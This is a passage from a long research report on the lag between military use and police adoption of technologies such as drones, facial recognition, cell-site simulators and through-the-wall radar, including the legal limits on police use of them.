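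The effect on numbers was immediate. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) draws on the list of approvals, which Lipton obtained for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, through a freedom of information request. The available counts do not all measure the same thing.

| Period or date | Count | What it counts |
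|---|---|---|
| 2018 to April 2025 | 976 | Waivers for first-responder drones |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | Over 1,000 | Public safety agencies with the new waiver |
| By March 2026 | Over 1,100 | New waivers |
| Late November 2026 | 1,600 | Entries on the FAA's public list |

Approvals rose from about 12 a month to about 100. Drones did not improve enough in the spring of 2025 to explain this, so most of the increase must have come from the new process, including applications from departments that the old one had deterred. Companies such as Axon and Flock Safety were also promoting these programs heavily, which would have raised demand anyway.

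The latest figure needs care because the FAA list includes fire departments and other public bodies, and some agencies appear more than once. A copy from August had 952 entries, fewer than the number of agencies that already had waivers in February, so the list evidently lags behind approvals and cannot be used to measure monthly growth.

None of these figures shows how many departments run a program. A department with a waiver has permission to fly, but it still has to buy launchpads, train pilots and connect the system to its emergency calls. Some departments may want a waiver only to send a drone around the far side of a building during a standoff. The FAA calls drone as first responder "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", so it has no separate list of programs.

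There may be far more waivers than active programs. When Fort Wayne got its waiver, the director of an association of public safety drone users estimated that about 40 agencies had programs and predicted 400 within a year. By then, the FAA had issued most of the 976 earlier waivers. DroneXL compares this forecast of programs with a count of waivers, which doesn't support its claim that events have overtaken the forecast.

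Flight numbers allow a very rough estimate of how many programs exist now. Axon told its shareholders in early 2026 that a first-responder drone takes off about every 30 seconds in the United States, or about 2,880 times a day. Chula Vista has averaged about nine flights a day since 2018. Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026) reports that Orlando's police flew more than 900 missions between October 2025 and June 2026, or three to four a day, while they were still testing their program. If other programs are similar, 2,880 flights a day would mean roughly 300 to 900 programs. The estimate relies on a company's claim to its investors, but it suggests that hundreds of agencies are running programs and that many waiver holders are not.

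The FAA may soon remove the need for most of these waivers. It has proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The rule could make such flights routine, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026). The final version was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

First-responder programs are a new way of using small drones, so they have no separate row. Both rows cover the United States, and the first police date for large drones refers to a federal agency.

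| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large surveillance drones | 1995 | 2005, border agency; by 2011 for local police, on loan | About 10 years; at most 16 for local police | Not yet | More than 31 years |
| Small drones | 1991 | By 2009 | At most 18 years; about 0 or negative if only quadcopters count | Probably by 2025 | At most about 34 years |

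## Research funded for soldiers and police at once: facial recognition

American defense and intelligence agencies paid for much of the early research on facial recognition, often with police in mind as users, and the resulting companies could sell to a sheriff and an army at the same time. The technology didn't depend on someone like Ross McNutt, who had to leave the Air Force and rebuild its camera before he could offer it to a police department. When research is shared like this, there may be no year in which a technology moves from the military to the police. Police tried facial recognition before its earliest known use by soldiers in the field.

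### Mug shots and the CIA

The first known attempt to make a computer recognize faces began in 1963 at Panoramic Research, a small company in California. Its co-founder, the mathematician Woody Bledsoe, addressed his results in *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) to the King-Hurley Research Group, a CIA front. He wanted to start with ten people. *The Secret History of Facial Recognition* (Raviv, 2020) reports that after 13 months the computer could not recognize any of them, because hair, expressions and age changed the pictures too much.

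Bledsoe then had students do the hardest part, marking the eyes, ears, nose and other features on each photograph, and the computer compared the distances between them. In 1967 he and Peter Hart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, tried this on two photographs each of about 400 white men. Their program mathematically turned every head to face forward and scaled it to a standard distance between the pupils. The computer finished a matching task in about three minutes, while the fastest of three people took six hours on a similar one. The computer's time doesn't include marking the photographs, which would have taken about 20 hours for the full set at the 40 photographs an hour that students had managed earlier.

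The 1967 test was meant to help police search their mug shots. The government again seems to have funded the work, and the paper stayed unpublished for what Hart called "government reasons". Police were therefore already among the intended users in the 1960s, although no department appears to have received the program.

### What FERET paid for

In September 1993 the Pentagon's counterdrug technology office started the Face Recognition Technology program, or FERET. The war on drugs had opened the military's surplus stores to police three years earlier. Tucker (2022) argues in *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure* that the drug war also replaced the Cold War as the main justification for research on automated face matching. According to *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, an official history from the National Institute of Standards and Technology,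 the program was meant to help "security, intelligence, and law enforcement personnel". Defense and police staff judged the 24 research proposals together and chose five teams, most of them at universities.

The program also paid for a shared set of photographs. Until then, most researchers had tested their software on their own pictures of fewer than 50 people. Many reported accuracy above 95%, but nobody could tell whose software was better because the test pictures differed. Between 1993 and 1996, FERET's photographers took 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. They photographed some of them again more than two years later, so researchers could measure the effect of aging.

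FERET's staff then ran the same tests on everyone's software. The first, in August 1994, used a gallery of 316 people and also measured how often the software matched a face that was not in the gallery. By September 1996 each program had to compare 3,323 images with 3,816 others, or about 12.7 million pairs. Groups without FERET funding could also take the tests.

The program had cost a little over $6.5 million when it ended in 1998. Much of the commercial software that police later bought can be traced to it. Visionics, which supplied the face-matching software in Tampa, grew out of a laboratory at Rockefeller University that had taken the program's tests without funding. Viisage, which supplied Pinellas County, licensed its method from MIT, one of the five funded teams. Seaskate found that few police departments could judge a salesman's claims, so an independent test probably helped these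 companies as much as the research money did.

### Scanning crowds in Tampa

London was the first city to connect face matching to street cameras, when the borough of Newham added Visionics software to a system of about 150 cameras in 1998. *The Tampa "Smart CCTV" Experiment* (Gates, 2010) calls it a police system, though the borough's own head of security explained it to the public. He wanted to reduce fear of crime and make criminals expect detection, which required only that the public believe the software worked.

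American police first used facial recognition on a large crowd at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, on January 28, 2001. Cameras photographed spectators without their knowledge. According to *Super Bowl Surveillance* (Woodward, 2001), software measured distances and angles between points on each face, such as the nostrils and the corners of the eyes, then searched a database of suspected terrorists and known criminals for a match. The system flagged more than a dozen people, but the police made no arrests. Route Fifty's *We can see clearly now* (2007) reports that every match was false.

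Tampa's police nevertheless put the same kind of software on 36 street cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district, that June. Visionics installed it for free. The department ended the project in August 2003, and its chief explained that the software had been reliable in testing but had produced no identifications or arrests, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition*.

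Although the system went two years without an identification, police logs show that the trial was much shorter. Stanley and Steinhardt (2002) obtained the logs under Florida's open-records law for *Drawing a Blank*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) report. Operators had recorded 14 matches over four days in July 2001, all of them wrong. In two cases, the person on the street and the person in the database were of different sexes. The department switched the system off on August 11, after about six weeks, and it was still off in December. A detective blamed a reorganization that required the department to train new officers.

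The system also captured very few faces, because an operator had to zoom in on each one by hand. On one busy Friday the operator captured 457 faces from an estimated 125,000 visitors. At that rate, if ten people in the database had come to Ybor City every Friday, the operator would have captured one of them about once every 27 weeks.

### Why booking photographs worked

Across the bay from Tampa, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office had much better results with software of the same generation. It started in 2001 with a Justice Department grant. TechBeat's *Florida Facial Recognition System Unmasks Identity, Boosts Arrests* (2010) explains that staff photographed everyone who arrived at the county jail and compared each picture with jail photographs from the previous seven years to catch people who gave false names.

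In 2004 the office extended the system to patrol cars. A deputy photographed a driver who had no identification and plugged the camera into the car's laptop, which showed possible matches within 30 seconds. Florida Trend's *Florida law enforcement's new tools of the trade* dates the first arrest from a search to 2004. On September 11 of that year, deputies at a mobile home park used the system on a woman who they thought had given a false name, and found four earlier photographs of her and two outstanding warrants. By its own count, published in a Justice Department magazine, the office credited the system with 496 arrests by 2009, and even a fraction of that would be a better record than Tampa's.

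The arithmetic of false matches explains much of the difference. Tampa's database held 30,000 mug shots, so scanning 457 faces in a night required about 13.7 million comparisons. Government tests at the time often set the software to accept one false match in every 1,000 comparisons, which would have given Tampa's operators almost 14,000 false alarms a night. They logged only three or four, so the software must have been set to require a very close resemblance, allowing perhaps one false match in four million comparisons if the other nights were equally busy. A setting that strict also makes the software miss more of the people who are in the database.

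These problems are smaller in a jail, where the prisoner stands still in good light and faces the camera. More than 60% of people arrested have been arrested before, according to American City & County's *Facial Recognition in Action*, so the database often contains the right match, whereas hardly anyone in a weekend crowd is wanted by the police. Mistakes also matter less, because a deputy checks the software's short list of possible matches, and fingerprints can settle any doubt while the person is in custody.

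By March 2014 the network had 193 partner agencies and 29 million images, two thirds of them from driver's licenses and state identity cards, according to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's presentation *Florida's Facial Recognition Network* (2014). The presentation also mentions a contract with a Pentagon program for irregular warfare and lists the military's Special Operations Command alongside the network's other partners. It doesn't explain either connection, but the armed forces evidently took some interest in the sheriff's network.

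### Face matching on the battlefield

The Pentagon also pursued face matching for its own use. After a truck bomb killed 19 American service members in Saudi Arabia in 1996, DARPA started a $50 million project to identify people from a distance. Woodward describes it as a way to spot known terrorists before they reached their targets. The equipment soldiers carried was more modest and worked at close range.

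Its first known use was in Kosovo. In 2001, American forces there used biometrics, the measurement of bodily features, to identify local workers entering their camps, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers Learn Importance of Biometrics*. The Army used the Biometrics Automated Toolset (BAT) for this work. Route Fifty's *Marines using biometrics to ID friends, foes in Afghanistan* (2013) reports that the Army tested the toolset in Kosovo before a Marine unit took it to Iraq in 2003.

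Soldiers probably identified people by their fingerprints and irises much more than by their faces. Route Fifty's *Biometrics on the front line* (2004) counted about 100 fingerprint and iris scanners at bases in Iraq, where troops used them to check employees and prisoners. The Biometric Automated Toolset (BAT) included a digital camera, but a stored photograph is not evidence of automatic face matching. The firmest evidence for when matching arrived is a Pentagon presentation, the Biometrics Task Force's *Biometric Automated Toolset (BAT) and Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE)* (2007). It describes a device weighing just over two pounds that could match faces, irises and fingerprints without a separate computer. The military planned to issue 6,664 of them. Handheld devices for patrols were still only planned in August 2004, so this one reached the field between then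 and September 2007.

In 2004, soldiers in Iraq and deputies in Pinellas were carrying similar equipment, a digital camera and a laptop with a database of faces. Neither group seems to have copied the other. Both bought from an industry that had developed from the same research.

The date American police first carried a self-contained handheld device is harder to find. Officers were using mobile devices to photograph and identify people on the street by April 2020, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and some had probably done so years earlier.

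### Counting the years for facial recognition

The table gives the number of years from each possible start to the first use in London, the first uses in Florida and the first arrest credited to the Pinellas system.

| Start | London, 1998 | Florida, 2001 | First Pinellas arrest, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, CIA-funded research begins | 35 | 38 | 41 |
| 1993, FERET begins | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2001, biometrics in Kosovo | −3 | 0 | 3 |
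| 2003, BAT reaches Iraq | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| 2007, latest date for handheld face matching | −9 | −6 | −3 |

Only the last three rows start from field use, as the definition of a first-use lag requires. The first two rows measure how long research took to become a product. Counting to the first arrest makes the lag longer, but the jail had been using its system for about three years by then. The lag for American police is therefore zero or negative, though counting from the CIA's funding would make it almost four decades.

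Defense money sped up the technology for every customer. Without FERET, the software would probably have reached police later, so a negative lag doesn't mean that the military contributed little. The lag was negative because a county jail had an easier use for the software than an infantry patrol did.

### From an abandoned tool to a routine one

The failures in Tampa hurt the industry for years. Virginia Beach also adopted street cameras with face matching and gave them up, and Boston's airport declined to use the technology in 2002 after tests in which it was right barely half the time. But the software was improving quickly. At a setting that allowed one false match in 1,000, programs failed to match two pictures of the same person 20% of the time in NIST's 2002 test and 1% of the time in its 2006 test. Sharper cameras had made skin texture visible, and better algorithms could correct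 for the angle of the head.

Those results came from testing cooperative people in controlled conditions. Patrick Flynn, one of the test's investigators, told Route Fifty that catching terrorists at a border was "a very different thing". A computer scientist whom Raviv interviewed said that software began to recognize faces in ordinary, imperfect pictures only in the 2010s, when developers could train neural networks on millions of faces from the internet.

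Meanwhile detectives had started using the software on pictures from crime scenes. In 2008 the sheriff's office in Pierce County, Washington, identified a suspect by comparing a photograph from a cash machine with 350,000 mug shots, Security Magazine (2008) reported. Such a picture is lower in quality than a booking photograph, but a detective is searching for only one face and has time to check the results.

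Small departments could soon do the same without buying anything. Popular Science's *The End Of Anonymity* describes the FBI's plan to let police across the country search more than 16 million mug shots, when the overwhelming majority of officers had no face-matching software of their own. The system opened in 2014. Shared access makes the spread lag very hard to measure, because a department will have no purchase order whether it searches for a face every week or never.

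Of the police uses of facial recognition, scanning crowds took the longest to return after being dropped. In 2022 Project NOLA, a private nonprofit that runs crime cameras in New Orleans, added facial recognition to its network, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The software sent alerts to police officers' phones when it recognized someone, and Freiberger, in *New Orleans' Secret AI Surveillance Makes Minority Report Real*, reports that it contributed to 34 arrests. Police in Tampa had tried much the same thing 21 years earlier. Police can evidently first use a technology more than a decade before it works well enough to keep. A forecaster looking at Tampa in 2003 might have counted facial recognition as a military-funded technology that police had rejected.

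Better software has not removed the errors. A 2019 NIST study of programs from more than 50 developers found that the programs falsely matched white men less often than other groups. Searches also cover far more records than they once did. If a program makes one false match in ten million comparisons, a search of Tampa's 30,000 mug shots will almost never produce a false match, but a search of 250 million records will produce 25 on average.

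### Immigration officers and local police in 2026

Officers can now search databases of that size from the street. By July 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were using face-matching technology built for the border to identify people inside the United States, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). When an officer points a phone at someone's face, their app, Mobile Fortify, returns the person's biographical details and any order to leave the country. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has made mistakes and that officers have used it on American citizens.

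Officers used the app widely in Minnesota in early 2026, when the government sent thousands of immigration agents there. The city of Minneapolis put the number of arrests at 4,000. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) calls the app integral to that campaign, but nobody has published how many of the arrests began with a scan.

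ICE has a second app for local police who do immigration work on its behalf. It compares a face with more than 250 million government records, and Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) indicates that some departments already had it in June. An internal document describes plans to offer it to more than 1,200 departments in 32 states, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). That would be about 7% of the country's state and local agencies.

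The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* notes that Customs and Border Protection developed this app, so the technology is moving from one civilian agency to others. It could move very fast, because ICE can give a thousand departments an app as soon as it approves their accounts, whereas police departments needed years to collect their few hundred mine-resistant trucks. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) describes how the agency is also joining its databases together. This would link a face to many other records.

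A roadside scan is easier than scanning a crowd, since the officer is close and can ask the person to face the phone. But it lacks some of the safeguards of a scan in a jail. The person may not be in the records, in which case any match is wrong, and the officer may have no fingerprints to check the match against.

### Rules on police use

For most of this history, police had few rules to follow. Officers were searching the Pinellas system about 8,000 times a month in 2016, 15 years after it started. They did not need reasonable suspicion, and nobody audited the searches for misuse, according to *Florida & Pinellas County Sheriff's Office* (2016), part of Georgetown Law's study The Perpetual Line-Up.

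In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, and several others followed. A city can forbid its police to use the technology, but it has no such authority over ICE. New Orleans passed an ordinance in 2022 that required a person to verify matches. According to Freiberger, the automatic alerts that police received from Project NOLA, a private group with its own cameras, may have violated the ordinance.

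On September 25, 2026, members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition systems and withhold some grants from states without similar bans. Earlier versions did not pass. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, connects the bill to two lawsuits the ACLU filed this year, in Maryland and Florida, for people police arrested after false matches.

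A few places can still write rules before their police start using facial recognition. Maui's police do not yet use it. In September 2026, a county council committee voted seven to one to approve limits on license plate readers but postponed a decision on a facial recognition bill, according to Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill, delays facial recognition technology* (2026).

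The table separates facial recognition in general from handheld devices. The ranges reflect the uncertain military dates.

| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, any form | Between 2001 and 2007 | 1998 in London; 2001 in the United States | −3 to −9 years in London; 0 to −6 in the United States | Not established | Not established |
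| Handheld face matching, US police | Between 2004 and 2007 | By 2020; 2004 if a camera plugged into a laptop counts | At most about 16 years; 0 to −3 from the 2004 date | Not established | Not established |
| Handheld face matching, US immigration officers | Between 2004 and 2007 | By 2025 | At most about 21 years | Not established | Not established |

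## What speeds a transfer up and what stops it

The lags measured so far run from about −20 years for stun weapons to as much as 44 for surplus rifles. The channel through which a technology reaches police explains some of that range, but politics and law matter too. A war or a crime wave can make police want equipment they had ignored for years, and a court or a city council can stop a device that works.

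### The boomerang effect

The best-known theory of why military methods come home is the boomerang effect, which the economists Coyne and Hall describe in *Tyranny Comes Home*. A government that intervenes in another country has to control people who do not want it there. Its own constitution and courts restrain it much less abroad than at home, and other countries can seldom make a power like the United States obey international law. Soldiers and officials can therefore experiment with surveillance and coercion that would meet resistance at home, and they later bring the methods back.

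Coyne and Hall name three channels through which methods and tools used abroad return home. Human capital is what people learned abroad, including their skills and their comfort with imposing order. Organizational dynamics are the changes those people make after they join a police department or a federal agency and rise through it. Physical capital is the equipment, which lets a government watch or control more people at lower cost. The exact number of channels isn't important, since Coyne's earlier article *Perfecting tyranny* lists four and Hall's *Implications for foreign intervention for domestic institutions* (2023) merges them into two.

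Equipment tends to spread with the people who have used it. Someone who has used a tool abroad knows what it can do, is likely to suggest it to an employer at home, and may win a promotion or a contract for it. Ross McNutt's surveillance airplane closely fits this pattern, as do the former gas officers who sold grenades to police in the 1920s. Surplus trucks fit it less well, because a sheriff who has never served in the military can order one from a website.

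Under the theory, conditions at home must also let the methods in, and Hall stresses crises. A frightened public accepts controls that it would normally reject, as airline passengers did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Crises also concentrate power in the central government. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, absorbed all or part of 22 agencies, and its grants later paid for police armored vehicles.

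Coyne and Hall build on the economist Robert Higgs, who argued that government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterward, but usually not to its old size. The American Conservative's *The Anti-Liberty Boomerang of U.S. Militarism* gives the example of airport security, where stricter searches were still in place 17 years after the September 11 attacks. The surplus program for police also began as a temporary measure, for the drug war, and then continued.

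### Veterans of the Philippines

The oldest evidence for the theory comes from the American conquest of the Philippines, which began in 1899. *The Racist Origins of U.S. Policing*, Majalla's reprint of an article by the sociologist Julian Go, describes several veterans of the war who went into police work. One of them, August Vollmer, became town marshal of Berkeley, California, in 1905 and put his whole force on bicycles. Around 1909 he was also marking crimes with pins on a map to see where they clustered and send officers there. Go traces both ideas to the war, in which the Army mapped the movements of insurgents and hunted them with small mobile units.

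Other veterans also brought military methods to police forces. James Robinson became Philadelphia's police chief in 1912 and trained officers with military drills. In the 1920s Smedley Butler, a Marine, set up checkpoints there and sent armed mobile units on hundreds of raids. Hall also cites Jesse Garwood and John Groome, who modeled a Pennsylvania force on the constabulary the Army had created in the Philippines.

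An opinion article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, argues that Go makes too much of Vollmer's service. It points out that he spent only one year in the Philippines, mostly on a gunboat, and that neither major biography treats the Army as a main reason for his police career. It concedes that his crime maps resembled a military tactic. The bicycles are a weak example because New York's police had formed a bicycle squad in 1895, four years before the war.

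Vollmer said he had studied military tactics since the Spanish-American War and used them to round up crooks, so some influence seems certain. It is harder to know how typical he was. Hall has clear documentation for at least four veterans of the Philippine Constabulary, and the records for the rest are poor. Even one well-placed veteran could have a wide effect, since Vollmer helped reorganize scores of departments. If his crime map came from the Army, it took about ten years or less to reach Berkeley. But a pin map is a tactic, so its lag doesn't belong among the equipment lags.

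The connection is more direct for SWAT teams. John Nelson had served in a Marine reconnaissance unit in Vietnam before he joined the Los Angeles police and proposed a squad on the same model. All 60 original members had military experience, and the department first deployed them in 1967.

### Crime, riots and other explanations

Los Angeles formed that squad both because a Marine had come home and because riots had left the police department feeling unable to control crowds. Nelson's superiors wanted a remedy, and the Vietnam War had provided a model and some trained men. We can't tell from this one case whether the department would have invented something similar without the war.

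The same problem affects the older cases. In *Julian Go, Policing Empires*, a review of Go's later book, Miller notes that New York's police became more military in the 1850s, but thinks fear of crime and frustration with an inefficient force explain this better than colonial precedents do. Miller also suspects that the struggle over voting rights mattered more than race for the London police, founded in 1829. Tear gas fits this criticism too, since the Paris police adopted it to deal with a gang of robbers before the French army had used it in battle.

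Police can also want military equipment when nothing unusual is happening. *Laundering Militarization* (Katzenstein 2023) draws on interviews and observation at SWAT trainings in Maryland between 2015 and 2018. Officers there described military equipment as a way to be prepared. A young county officer said the job required them to be ready for "things that we can't even imagine." That standard has no obvious upper limit, because a department can always imagine a worse emergency.

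Real emergencies make it easier to argue for a transfer. Baltimore's murders rose from around 200 a year to around 350 after Freddie Gray died from injuries he suffered in police custody in 2015, and McNutt's company presented its surveillance flights as a way to solve them. Hall attributes the spread of military methods partly to veterans, who make up 19% of police officers but 6% of the population. Their presence probably makes departments more receptive, but it cannot explain why Baltimore hired the airplane in 2016 and not five years earlier. The rise in murders explains the timing better.

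American police methods have also spread abroad. After the Second World War, History News Network reports, Vollmer helped reform the police in occupied Germany, and Byron Engle, a policeman from Kansas City, introduced handcuffs and tear gas to the police in Japan. In *The Imperial History of US Policing*, an interview with Berger, the historian Stuart Schrader argues that American experts on counterinsurgency, the suppression of rebellions, relied on familiar police methods and spread them abroad. Police leaders also lobbied for a "war on crime" before most politicians or voters had taken up the idea. Miller prefers Go's alternative term, "imperial feedback," which allows for the possibility that each side changes the methods before passing them back.

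Some critics object to the word "militarization". Higate (2025), in *Policing Empires*, complains that Go uses it as a catch-all, and Katzenstein argues that American police were never free of military influence, so there is no civilian past to restore. These objections matter a great deal for a history of police culture but much less for dating when police acquired an armored truck, since a department either has one or doesn't.

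Coyne and Hall's choice of cases is a larger problem for forecasting. They chose surveillance, militarized police, drones and torture for their relevance to current debates, and they say the chapters illustrate the theory, not test it. In every case, methods used abroad came into domestic use, so the book cannot show how often this happens.

Coyne and Hall's theory also explains fairly well why military tools would tend to reach police, but legislators can't use it to judge whether to expect one in three years or 30. Hall writes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to know in advance when or how a tool will return, and a review published by LSE also notes that the theory sets no time limit. A tool that has not arrived after 40 years is therefore no evidence against the theory.

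One of Hall's dates could change the earlier estimates. She cites Brown University researchers who found that the Pentagon began transferring drones to police departments in 2005. The transfers do not show that police flew the drones, but if a department flew one that year, police were using small military drones at least four years before the 2009 date given above, and the lag from the Gulf War falls from at most 18 years to at most 14.

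### What secrecy does to objections

People cannot object to a technology they have never heard of. Dayton discussed surveillance flights in public and then dropped the idea, while Baltimore began its flights without telling the city council. Cell-site simulators, the phone trackers often called Stingrays, stayed out of public debate for much longer.

The simulator attracts phones by broadcasting a stronger signal than the real towers. The operator can then ignore all but one phone and measure its signal from several places to locate it. Bystanders' phones connect too, so a judge who understood the device might well want to limit its use.

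FBI technicians used an early cell-site simulator in 1995 to find the hacker Kevin Mitnick. Miami-Dade's police bought one in 2003, before a trade summit where they expected protests. The first press reports of police use came eight years later. The date when soldiers first used one does not seem to be public, so the lag between military and police use is unknown. Given how early the FBI had the device, law enforcement may even have used it before soldiers did.

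Federal regulators allowed the manufacturer to sell to local police on condition that departments coordinated with the FBI, which then had them sign nondisclosure agreements. The agreement that a sheriff's office near Buffalo, New York, signed in 2012 allowed the FBI to ask for a criminal case to be dropped if continuing it would reveal information about the device. Police elsewhere applied for court orders without explaining what they planned to use. Defendants could not challenge a search they didn't know about, so appeals courts rarely had a case to decide.

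By 2015, Baltimore's police had used cell-site simulators about 4,300 times in eight years, a detective testified. The Justice Department began requiring its own agents to get warrants in most cases that September, and a Maryland appeals court ruled in 2016 that Baltimore's police needed them too. Local police had simulators for about 12 years, counting from Miami-Dade's purchase, before clear rules began to appear.

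Police kept using cell-site simulators after the public learned about them. By late 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had identified 75 agencies that had them, in 27 states and Washington, DC. Police would probably have bought them even if the public had known from the start, perhaps a few years later and with a warrant requirement. Secrecy seems to have delayed the rules more than it sped up the purchases, though we can't know how many councils would have refused.

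Through-the-wall radar stayed obscure for less time. An officer holds the device against an outside wall, and it sends radio waves through the wall and detects movement, even breathing, from small changes in the reflections. It shows that a person is inside and roughly how far away they are, but it doesn't produce a picture.

ACLU of Massachusetts' *See through the wall sensors came to US police from military* traces through-the-wall sensors to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon was preparing to send hand-held versions to Iraq in 2006, and the US Marshals Service was buying them by 2012, a lag of about six years. But engineers at Georgia Tech had already built a "radar flashlight" for police in the late 1990s, with money from the National Institute of Justice. Police don't seem to have used it in operations.

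Most people learned about the radar from a court case. In 2013, officers in Wichita, Kansas, pointed one at a house before going in to arrest a man for violating his parole. A federal appeals court described the episode in December 2014 and warned that the device raised serious legal questions, but it upheld the entry because the officers had other reasons to think he was home. The next month, USA Today reported that at least 50 law enforcement agencies had such radars. Police had not drawn attention to them, and because the device is inconspicuous, that kept it hidden almost as well as a nondisclosure agreement would have.

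### Limits on soldiers, not on equipment

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorized it. Congress passed the Act in 1878, when southern politicians wanted to stop federal troops from policing elections. The Act has large exceptions. The Insurrection Act lets a president send troops in some emergencies, and the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover National Guard units under a governor's command.

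For a long time it was unclear how much help the military could legally give police, short of making arrests. In 1973 the Army supplied armored personnel carriers and advice to federal officers besieging Native American activists at Wounded Knee, South Dakota. Judges in the trials that followed disagreed about whether this help was legal.

In 1981 Congress passed a law that allowed the armed forces to share information with police, lend them equipment and bases, train them to use the equipment and, in some circumstances, operate it for them. Soldiers still could not take a direct part in a search, seizure or arrest. Kraska is referring to this change when he observes that the old restrictions have eroded since the early 1980s. The law also provided the legal basis for the counterdrug transfers of 1990.

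The law can also let police benefit from military equipment without a transfer. In October 2002, when two snipers were killing people around Washington, DC, the Army flew surveillance planes over the area with law enforcement agents on board to pass information to officers on the ground. Police had the help of a military sensor within days. Such loans show that the law was hardly an obstacle, though they don't end a first-use lag.

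Courts still sometimes enforce the limits on soldiers. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops for police work in Los Angeles, though an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Neither ruling affected what equipment the city's own police could buy.

### Warrants for new sensors

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search a home. In *Kyllo v. United States*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether using a sensor on a home from across the street counts as a search. Federal agents had scanned Danny Kyllo's house in Florence, Oregon, with a thermal imager in January 1992. The garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. A judge issued a warrant partly on that evidence, and the agents found more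 than 100 plants.

In June 2001 the Court ruled five to four that the scan was itself a search. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's test, police need a warrant to use a device that is "not in general public use" if it reveals details of the home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. Police had started using thermal imagers about 25 years before the ruling, so it had no effect on the first-use lag, and more departments kept buying them afterward.

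Police can get around the first part of the test more easily as a device becomes more common. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, pointed out that manufacturers had already made thousands of imagers and that anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. Since 2014 consumers have been able to buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone for a few hundred dollars. Under the test's wording, a court could decide that such cameras are now in general public use and that police no longer need a warrant to point one at a house, though courts have been slow to do so.

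*Kyllo* therefore protects people best in the first years after a sensor leaves the military, when only a few police departments have it. A company that later sells a cheap version to homeowners may unintentionally remove the legal restriction on police use of the sensor.

Aircraft raised a similar issue earlier. In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet without a warrant, partly because private helicopters could legally fly that low. Cheap drones could strengthen that argument. Alaska's supreme court rejected it in 2024, ruling that under the state constitution police needed a warrant to photograph a yard from an airplane with a zoom lens.

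In another line of cases, courts consider how much police can learn about a person, regardless of how common the device is. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a suspect's past locations from phone companies. The Supreme Court ruled that they needed a warrant for seven days or more of such records, because a long history of someone's movements reveals so much about their life.

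The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to Baltimore's surveillance flights in June 2021. The police argued that people appeared only as dots and that the airplanes did not fly at night, which broke up the tracks. The court decided, by eight votes to seven, that these limits did not protect people enough. Analysts could combine several days of tracks with other information, such as the house where a dot started each morning, and work out who the person was. Looking through the recordings was therefore a search, and the police had no warrant. The dissenting judges thought the court was interfering with a city's attempt to deal with an exceptional number of murders.

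The flights had already lost their donor, so the decision was not what ended them. It is more likely to affect the next city that considers them, at least in the five states the Fourth Circuit covers: Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Courts elsewhere can disagree, and the close vote makes that somewhat more likely.

Courts have disagreed about searches of large location databases. A geofence warrant requires a company such as Google to find every phone that was near a crime scene at a certain time. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in 2024 that these warrants are unconstitutional. In early 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Chatrie v. United States*, a geofence case from Virginia, so any reading of *Carpenter* has to take that case into account.

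### Weapons that police have not adopted

The clearest examples of military technologies that have not reached police are weapons. The American military revealed a heat beam called the Active Denial System in 2001. A dish on a truck sends out millimeter waves, which are shorter than the waves in a microwave oven and heat only a very thin layer of skin. The pain makes people move away within seconds. The military sent the system to Afghanistan in 2010 and brought it home the same year without using it.

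That summer the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department installed a smaller version in a jail to stop fights between prisoners. The ACLU objected that it amounted to torture, and the department does not appear to have used it on anyone. In June 2020, during protests near the White House, a military police officer asked whether a heat beam was available, but the local National Guard didn't have one.

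The heat beam is large and expensive, and a 2007 test put an airman in the hospital with burns. Police could buy the acoustic hailing device as a loudspeaker, but the heat beam has no harmless use. It is a slightly unfair case to use as evidence about police, because the armed forces were also unwilling to use it.

Armed drones are a better test because the military has used them constantly. American forces first fired missiles from a Predator in combat in October 2001. By the end of 2025, more than 24 years later, no American police department was publicly known to have used a drone armed with a lethal weapon, so the case is censored.

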